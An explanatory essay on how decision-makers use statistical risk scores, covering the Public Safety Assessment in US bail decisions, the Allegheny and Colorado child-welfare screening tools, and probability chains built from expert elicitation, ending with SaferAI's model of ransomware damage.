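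No trial seems to have asked clinicians for a probability before and after they consulted a language model, so nobody knows whether they would make the radiologists' two errors. Double counting could be a greater danger with a chatbot than with an X-ray program, because the chatbot's estimate may be based only on what the doctor has typed. Suppose a doctor suspects a urinary infection, describes the patient in a way that suggests one, and receives an estimate of 90%, the figure GPT-4 gave for a man whose real chance of infection was at most 8%. If she treats that estimate as an independent second opinion, she counts her own suspicion twice.

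## Risk scores in decisions on release before trial

When a judge detains someone before trial, nobody sees what that person would have done if released, so researchers can't check the decision as they could check the radiologists in the last experiment, against a panel of specialists. US judges decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free until the trial, under what conditions, and whether he must first deposit money. Many courts give them a risk score. One of the best known comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases.

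### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. It assesses the risk of three events before the case ends: a missed court date that leads to a warrant, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

Anyone can work out the scores by hand. Suppose that Ray, who is 21, already had a charge pending when police arrested him for theft. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanor, and he missed one court date last year. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide for the tool's users:

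| Fact about Ray | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

The third prediction is a yes-or-no "violence flag", which appears when a defendant's score reaches four points. Ray has two points, one for the pending charge and one for the conviction. If police had arrested him for assault instead of theft, he would have two more and the flag would appear.

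According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each area must write its own matrix matching these scores to conditions of release before a judge can use them to choose those conditions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, Ray's pair of scores leads to the strictest of four levels of supervision. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair at risk level 4 of 5, and a violence flag would raise it to 5. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the matrix recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return.

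The points reflect patterns in past cases, but local officials decide how strict the matrix is. A judge who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell whether it is strict because people with these scores often miss court or are arrested again, or because the officials were cautious.

### What the score leaves to the judge

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 felony cases in which the defendant spent time out of jail before the case ended. In 862 of these cases, the defendant had the same two scores as Ray. Of those defendants, 258 (30%) missed a court date and 232 (27%) were charged with a new crime. Ray's scores therefore place him in a group in which seven out of ten people came to court every time, but they don't show whether he would be one of the seven.

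Even the highest scores correspond to fairly modest risks. Among defendants with a score of 6 for new arrests, about 30% had a new charge, but only 18% had a new felony charge, and fewer than 3% had one in the three most serious classes. The violence flag was associated with roughly double the rate of new violent charges, 8.7% compared with 4.0%.

The judge has to decide whether Ray resembles that group. Ray may have missed his court date because he was in hospital, which is case information that the PSA cannot use. Without the missed date, his scores would be 3 and 4, and his supervision level in Bernalillo County would be one step lower.

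The group may also be the wrong one. In Bernalillo County, the share of defendants who missed court rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 33.5% after it, although the points system stayed the same. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a 2022 state supreme court order that required extra hearings, which gave people more chances to miss one. They also found almost no correlation between age and new charges, yet Ray gets two points for being young. This is a good reason for the county to check the points, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because young people have had less time to build up a record and may still be riskier than older people with the same record.

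Studies elsewhere have found larger problems. Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, concluded that the PSA predicted none of its three outcomes accurately in Vermont and advised the state not to adopt it. Incomplete criminal records may partly explain this. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports that the tool was poor at predicting who would miss court and fair at predicting new arrests, and that it predicted both better for white defendants than for Native American defendants.

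If the judge accepts 30% as Ray's chance of missing court, she must still decide whether that is high enough to hold him, which depends on her decision threshold. In 2023, Bernalillo County removed the word "detain" from its matrix because the PSA was never meant to recommend detention, but it did not change the supervision levels.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The Bernalillo figures cover only people who were free for at least part of the time before their case ended. Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 closed cases because the defendant was never free. The judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

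Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. The judge releases 60, and police rearrest 12 of them. She detains the other 40. The table shows three possibilities for what those 40 would have done if released, all equally consistent with the court's records. A decision counts as correct if the judge releases someone who would stay out of trouble or detains someone who would not.

| Detained people who would have had a new arrest if free | Rate for all 100 people | Judge's correct decisions | Correct decisions if a tool had released everyone |
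|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 | 40% | 76 | 60 |
| 8 of 40 | 20% | 56 | 80 |
| 2 of 40 | 14% | 50 | 86 |

In the first row, the judge has noticed something that the score does not reflect, and she does much better than a tool that would release all 100. In the second row, she does no better than choosing at random. In the third, she has mostly detained the wrong people. The court's records cannot show which row is true, so nobody can tell from them whether the judge or the tool is better. Even the meaning of the score is unclear from the records, since the true rate for the group could be 14% or 40%.

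Researchers who assume that the detained people would have behaved like the released people with the same score are choosing the second row, where the judge knows nothing useful beyond the score. This assumes an answer to the very question they want to answer, which is whether the judge knows something more.

### The trial in Dane County

Random assignment avoids part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County that randomly assigned whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The data cover 1,891 first arrests. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the scores, so showing the scores to the judge could affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

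Suppose each half of such a trial has 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, but randomisation makes the number about the same in both. If judges without the scores give signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and judges with the scores give them to only 580 such people, the scores must have led to about 20 more unnecessary demands for cash. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary demands in either half.

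The judges often disagreed with the PSA's recommendation, and showing it to them reduced the disagreement only a little:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

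Judges agreed with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw it. Seeing the PSA did not significantly change their error rate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. The data are interim and cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so a small benefit or harm could still emerge.

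The PSA alone did not determine bail for any defendant in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how it would have performed. They used the known outcomes of people who received signature bonds and calculated the best and worst results that the unknown outcomes would allow. Even under the assumptions most favorable to the PSA, its recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants.

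How much this matters depends on how bad one error is relative to the other. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent offences, they were clearly better even if an unnecessary demand is only 0.35 times as bad as the offence. The researchers tried ratios from one hundredth to one hundred and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

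Much of the PSA's disadvantage could come from the county's strict matrix rather than from the PSA's predictions, and the county could change the matrix without changing the scores. The matrix recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, but only about 5% had a new violent charge. By that measure, following the matrix would have led to unnecessary demands for cash from at least 31 of every 100 defendants, however well the scores ranked them. The judges demanded cash from about 25%, so at least 20 of every 100 defendants faced an unnecessary demand.

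Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too made more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the judges did. This result is a poor guide to how a current model would do, because Llama 3 is now old and they used a single prompt, which didn't include figures for how often defendants get into trouble.

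They then looked for cases in which showing the judge the PSA would help. This seemed worthwhile only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and limiting it to them would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

### When judges depart from the recommendation

A fairer way to compare predictions is to hold leniency constant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city used its own tool, which, like the PSA, scored defendants from 1 to 6. The judges rejected the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

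Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants as the judge, say 80%, but always picks those with the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's released defendants miss court or are arrested again, she must have chosen less well than the rule rather than released more people, because both release the same number.

The rule would free some people whom the judge detained, so the missing outcomes are a problem here too. The researchers addressed this by using differences between judges. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. For example, judges who release 80% of the defendants scoring below a certain cut-off might see trouble from 12% of those released, while judges who release 90% see trouble from 13%. Extending this line to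 a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for a rule that frees everyone below the cut-off. Repeating the calculation for many cut-offs gives a figure to compare with each judge's results.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the data. This is fairly safe for low scores, because many judges release nearly everyone who has one. The results were also similar when the researchers drew the line differently. Without the comparison between judges, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from zero, if every detained person would have caused trouble, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

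Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode its recommendations, while the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. The version of the paper for the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares.

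The better judges were no more experienced than the others. They had similar political affiliations, released similar shares of defendants, and rejected recommendations about as often and for people with similar records. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to lie in how they used information that the tool did not have:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be dangerous.
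- After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.
- In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

These explanations are tentative, but they fit Meehl's broken-leg example well. Both groups saw facts that the tool lacked, and only a few judges could tell which of those facts were strong evidence.

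Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best judges reliably. This makes it difficult to let only those judges depart from the tool and make the others follow it. An audit of one judge's overrides would be similarly imprecise.

The judges in this city also had little chance to learn about defendants in person. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from both lawyers may have more useful information, though they also have more opportunities to be misled.

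The findings from Dane County and this city conflict less than they appear to, because the studies involved different tools and judges and made different comparisons. In Dane County, the researchers compared judges with a recommendation that incorporated the county's strict matrix, and the judges did better partly because they required cash bail less often. The other study compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that was exactly as lenient as that judge, and most judges did worse than the rule.

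### How recommendations change incentives

A recommendation can also influence a judge without changing her estimate of the risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when a recommendation was added to unchanged predictions. The economist Alex Albright, who studied the change, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that the recommendation protects the judge, who can point out that she followed the official advice if a defendant commits a crime after release.

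Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little to improve safety.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, found that the tools have had modest effects at most across all cases. It found no evidence that judges defer to them too much. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence declined over time. The review also reports that few validation studies check calibration, so courts often know that a score of 5 means a higher risk than a score of 4, but not what probability either score represents.

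The review's evidence on whether machines predict better than judges is mixed. In the best-known study, from 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. In simulations, the model could have cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. The judges had released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them, which suggests that much of their error was inconsistency.

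### Whether accuracy is the right test

All of these studies evaluate decisions by whether defendants later missed court or had a new arrest. One objection is that this is the wrong test, because a defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted of the charge and can lose his job or his home if detained. If a court detains everyone who resembles Ray, about seven in ten will lose their liberty even though they would not have missed court. On this view, whether the state may do that is a question about rights that better predictions cannot settle.

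The objection is right about the threshold. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, a strict judge and a lenient one may simply disagree about which error is worse. Some disputes about fairness also come down to values. When two groups have different rates of new arrests, a tool generally cannot make a high score equally reliable for both and also give both the same rate of false alarms, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Because the tool predicts arrests rather than crimes, a group that police watch more closely will also look riskier than it is.

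Accuracy matters even to someone who cares mainly about rights. Whatever share of defendants a court detains, poor predictions mean that more of those detained would have caused no trouble if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore held each judge's release rate constant and tested only whether the judge had chosen the right people to release. By that test, most judges' departures from the tool led to more harm without increasing the number of people released.

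This reply works only if preventing misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain one person rather than another. A judge might release a single mother and detain a man with a slightly lower risk because detention would put her children into care. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could fairly count such a decision as an error. They also found similar results when they analysed different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants separately, which makes such hidden preferences a less likely explanation. At sentencing, judges may lawfully weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a justified decision could look like a bad prediction in the same comparison.

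## Risk scores in screening reports of child abuse and neglect

Bail tools predict missed court dates and new arrests, which are roughly what a judge has to consider. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, use a risk score that estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. But they have to judge whether the child may be in danger now.

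### What the screener hears and what the tool reads

A teacher, neighbour or relative phones the county's hotline, and a call screener records the allegation. State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool plays no part in those. For other reports, the county chooses whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). These reports range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. In the same article, Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, says workers make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

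Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff used the first version. The screener ran the tool only after gathering information, assessing the risk to the child and recommending whether to investigate. A supervisor saw the screener's report and the score, then made the final decision. The tool drew on county records about the people named in the report. Its listed inputs include demographic facts, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, publicly funded mental health care and use of public benefits, but not what the caller had just said.

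The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model placed children in risk groups numbered 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest number that either model gave to any child in the report. The county later dropped the model for repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to a review of research on the tool by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

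A score on this scale is easy to misread as a probability. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that, for a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal from home below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Someone who took 15 out of 20 to mean 75% would overestimate the risk fivefold. In 76% of pairs of one child who was later removed and one who stayed at home, the Colorado tool gave the removed child the higher score. The Allegheny tool did so in 72% of pairs, and guessing would do so in 50%.

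Allegheny's scores now also set the default decision on whether to investigate. If the score is 18 or more and a child in the household is under 16, the software selects an investigation. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation. In both cases, the screener sees a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of the number. Supervisors can change the default, and the county says they regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

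### A calibrated answer to another question

Suppose 1,000 reports receive a score of 2, and courts remove children in 10 of these cases within two years. A tool that puts the chance of removal at 1% is calibrated for this group. But in 20 of the reports, a neighbour says that a toddler is alone in a flat right now, and in 12 of those 20 the neighbour is right. The mothers had gone to work after their babysitters let them down. The county helps them find childcare, and no court removes any of the children.

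For those 20 reports, the chance that a child was in danger during the call was 60%. The tool's 1% was still a good estimate of the chance of removal for the group with that score, but a screener who took the 1% as the chance of danger would leave a toddler alone.

A high score can also mislead the screener. A family whose older children have been in foster care may have a 40% chance of another removal within two years, while today's caller reports only that a child has missed three days of school. The score may be accurate for the next two years even if a visit tonight would find nothing wrong.

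Removal also depends on what the agency does, which creates a problem like the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Suppose that 10% of the reported children in each of two neighbourhoods live in conditions that would lead a judge to remove them. The agency investigates 60% of reports from the first neighbourhood and 30% from the second, and always discovers the truth when it investigates. Its records will show that 6% of reported children were removed in the first neighbourhood and 3% in the second. A model trained on such records, however many there are, will predict removals correctly but rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the reported children there are in no greater danger.

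The developers had reasons to predict a substitute outcome. Deaths and serious injuries are closer to what a screener fears, but they are rare and therefore hard to predict. Illinois tried a private company's tool that predicted them directly. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, says the tool gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury and missed children who did die. According to Cheng and colleagues, Illinois dropped the tool after a brief trial, partly because of its high error rate.

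Removals are more common, and they are informative about harm. Grimon and Mills compared the Colorado scores with hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. This gives a screener good reason to look at the score, provided she knows that it concerns the next two years.

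The county's public descriptions make it harder to know what the score predicts. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the design team, said in a video quoted by MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* that the tool estimates the chances "that this child will be removed from the home". One county page describes the predicted event as "future involvement in child welfare". The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A reader of that last description could reasonably but wrongly take a low score as evidence that a child is safe.

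### A software fault that tested the screeners

After the tool went into use, the county discovered that some of the tool's scores had been wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained data, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, which allowed researchers to test whether staff followed wrong scores. It would have been unethical to falsify scores for such a test.

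De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score that each report should have received and compared it with the score staff saw. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed the county's decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's introduction, probably because it had a limited number of investigators, but it chose different families. At the time, staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out any report with a foster-care score of 18 or more. Among reports whose correct score was in that range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

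Staff also departed from the score more often when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among the families investigators visited in that band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports for which the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to screen out, compared with 66% of all reports with that requirement.

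De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as evidence for keeping people in charge of the decision. It is good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it does not show that they knew better than a working tool, because the researchers judged them against the tool's own corrected score. Staff could still open the original records, so they may have seen the earlier reports that the faulty query had missed. Someone who ignored the score completely would also have investigated the families whose scores were too low more often, because those families' records were worse. It probably also helped that a screener who made her recommendation before running the tool had already formed a view when she saw the wrong score.

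Most of the errors were also small, and they were not random. In a later regression analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed the general pattern but found a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when screening a family out required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners, unlike those who will replace them, had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had worked without the tool. In an agency with high staff turnover, fewer people may therefore notice the next fault.

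### What screeners knew that the tool did not

Cheng and colleagues used data from the tool's first two years to estimate what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone. The investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

A smaller gap in investigation rates does not necessarily mean better decisions. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a difference could be justified if children in one group were more often in danger. They also found that the tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it on. Their interviews suggest that this comparison was unfair, because staff were trying to achieve something else. Neither comparison shows whose decisions would have protected more children.

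In another study (Kawakami et al., 2022), some of the same researchers watched the screeners at work and interviewed them. According to the county's review, the screeners used details of the allegation to work out what was causing the trouble in a family, then relied on the score or overruled it accordingly. Suppose a family's record contains five earlier reports. The reports are worrying if five different teachers made them, but much less so if one parent made them all during a custody dispute. A tool that counts earlier reports would treat both cases alike. A screener who knows about the dispute may have nearly as strong a reason to overrule the score as the broken leg provides in Meehl's example.

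But the screeners did not know which records the tool used or how much each counted. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out, and one asked a researcher to explain it. A screener who doesn't know that the score already reflects the family's history may add that history again on top of a high score, much as the radiologists counted one cloudy patch twice. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

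In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually said that the algorithm relied too heavily on history and left out the context, and they rarely changed their decision. Their explanation is fair, but it would apply to almost any score from such a tool, so it cannot help distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

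### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of this research shows whether a risk score makes children safer. Grimon and Mills tested that in a trial in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer. They worked with the designers of the local tool, a team led by Vaithianathan, who also co-leads the research programme that the study belongs to.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a random half of the households, they could see the score after someone had read out the full allegation. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment. The teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and the researchers followed them through statewide hospital records.

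The control group had 166 hospital admissions involving an injury per 1,000 children. The group with scores had about 34 fewer per 1,000, a reduction of 21%. The p-value was 0.068, and the standard error implies that the true effect could range from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% reduction.

The trial's main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them, and a simple count of the relevant visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). All six measures improved, though. When a team tried to look up a score but found it temporarily unavailable, the children fared about as well as the control group, which makes it more likely that seeing the score caused the improvement.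 The trial found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and a high score made an investigation hardly more likely in either group, so sending investigators to children with high scores does not explain the result. With the tool, at each level of risk, the teams investigated more children whose hospital records showed harm and fewer healthier ones, especially in complicated cases. Their notes also changed, apparently giving more attention to family structure and to recent changes in a family's circumstances.

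Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. They also point out that a child at high risk may gain little from another visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year. The tool's target is a substitute in a second way, because even a perfect forecast of harm would not show whether an investigation could prevent it.

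This explanation is plausible, but it requires risk scores to have improved decisions even though those decisions barely followed the scores. The evidence from the notes is suggestive at best, and the result needs to be replicated before another county relies on it.

The trial is also a poor guide to Allegheny's current system, in which a high score makes investigation the default. The Colorado teams had no default to overrule, and their training included examples of when a score should not settle the matter. For instance, a child with no record must still get an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises a before-and-after comparison by Stanford researchers, which found that after the county adopted the tool, it investigated more high-scoring children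 and fewer low-scoring ones. Removals also fell, but other policies changed in the same years and the later period included the pandemic.

A second randomised study, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found that staff did act on high scores. It evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The fall in reports may mean that the children were safer, but some of it could have occurred because children in foster care no longer lived with the families that people had been reporting. Any tool that predicts placement will also look more accurate if its high scores make placement more likely, even if it has become no better at recognising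 danger.

### The criticism and the county's reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, analysed the Allegheny tool. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, the ACLU found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The second finding is unsurprising given the tool's choice of records, because a parent who receives publicly funded mental health care appears in the county's data, while one who pays a private therapist may not.

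The county replies that staff can overrule the tool and that racial gaps narrowed after its introduction. Its main evidence comes from an earlier draft of Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They estimated that, for the highest-risk reports, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three researchers helped design the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied the tool's first version, found no significant effect on racial disparities. The difference in findings may come from the version of the tool as well as the method.

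The ACLU and the county could both be right about race, because a tool can give Black families higher scores while the staff who use it treat families more equally than before. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this, since the 9-point gap when staff used the tool was somewhat smaller than the gap before they had it. But the county's evidence is about race, so it does not address the complaint about disability.

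A smaller racial gap would not satisfy everyone. In a 2022 study, Logan Stapleton and other researchers, several of whom also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues, discussed such tools with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and charity administrators. Most reactions were negative. Participants feared more surveillance of families, and some thought the county would do more good by giving the money to the families. The county's review says that the concerns "did not appear justified" and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, but that evidence cannot settle how a county should spend its money.

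The tool is still in use ten years after its introduction. PMC Intelligence Desk reported in July 2026 that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry, open since 2022, had published no findings. The same newsletter describes a $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive tools in child welfare, with up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each. The funding notice is for models capable of "forecasting maltreatment". No agency has a complete record of maltreatment to train a model on, so each will have to choose a recorded event to predict instead.

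## Risk models whose missing numbers come from experts or language models

Child-protection agencies can train a tool on a recorded event, even if it is not quite the event they care about. Other decisions concern events with no record. For example, governments and AI companies want to know how much more damage criminals will do once an AI can help them break into company networks. The usual method is to split the event into steps, judge the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Experts supply these probabilities, and language models have begun to do so too.

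### How errors grow along a chain

Nuclear engineers took up this method in the 1970s, when they had records of failed pumps and valves but very few of damaged reactors. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what it could lead to. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both use the same rule, which for an event that needs three steps is

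P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Suppose an attack needs five steps. An analyst who gives each step a 30% chance of succeeding gets 0.24% for the whole attack, while a colleague who gives each step 50% gets 3.1%. Neither estimate looks unreasonable for any single step, but the results differ by a factor of 13.

The error in the product depends largely on whether the individual estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, some too high and others too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. If all five are too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 7.6. Asking more people reduces the random errors but not a bias they all share.

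It is easy to forget that the probability of each later step should be estimated given success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average group passes any one step 50% of the time, and multiplying that average across the five steps gives a 3.1% chance of passing them all. The true figure is about 30%, because a group that has passed the first step is probably skilled and will probably pass the rest.

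The number of steps also affects the answer. An analyst who never rates a single step above 90% can give an attack a probability of at most 59% if she splits it into five steps, and at most 35% with ten. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which makes the total too low.

### Getting numbers from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. One common version, the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), works roughly like this:

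1. The organisers define each quantity precisely and give every expert the same background material.
2. Each expert privately states the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how sure she is that the truth lies within her range.
3. The experts see one another's answers and reasons and discuss them.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers, and the organisers combine these.

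IDEA is a modern form of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. In the original method, the experts never met. They answered in writing, received anonymous feedback and answered again, so that nobody would defer to the most senior expert. In the best-known early study, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could tell whether the final answers were more accurate.

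Delphi studies usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. An expert answers each question with three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. If she is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest.

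Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If two answers fall below her range, four fall above it and the other 14 split evenly, she scores about 0.08, compared with 1 for the ideal pattern. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, since anyone can include the true answer by giving a uselessly wide range. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

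Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 elicitation studies, using some of the known-answer questions to set the weights and the others to check the result. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, because calibration alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights. The method also assumes that an expert who does well on the known-answer questions will do well on the unknown one, which is harder to believe the more the questions differ.

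### SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used elicitation to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models, whose attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. The model it examines most closely concerns a criminal group of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

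They first estimated the damage without AI:

| Factor | Best estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected damage per year | about $102 million |

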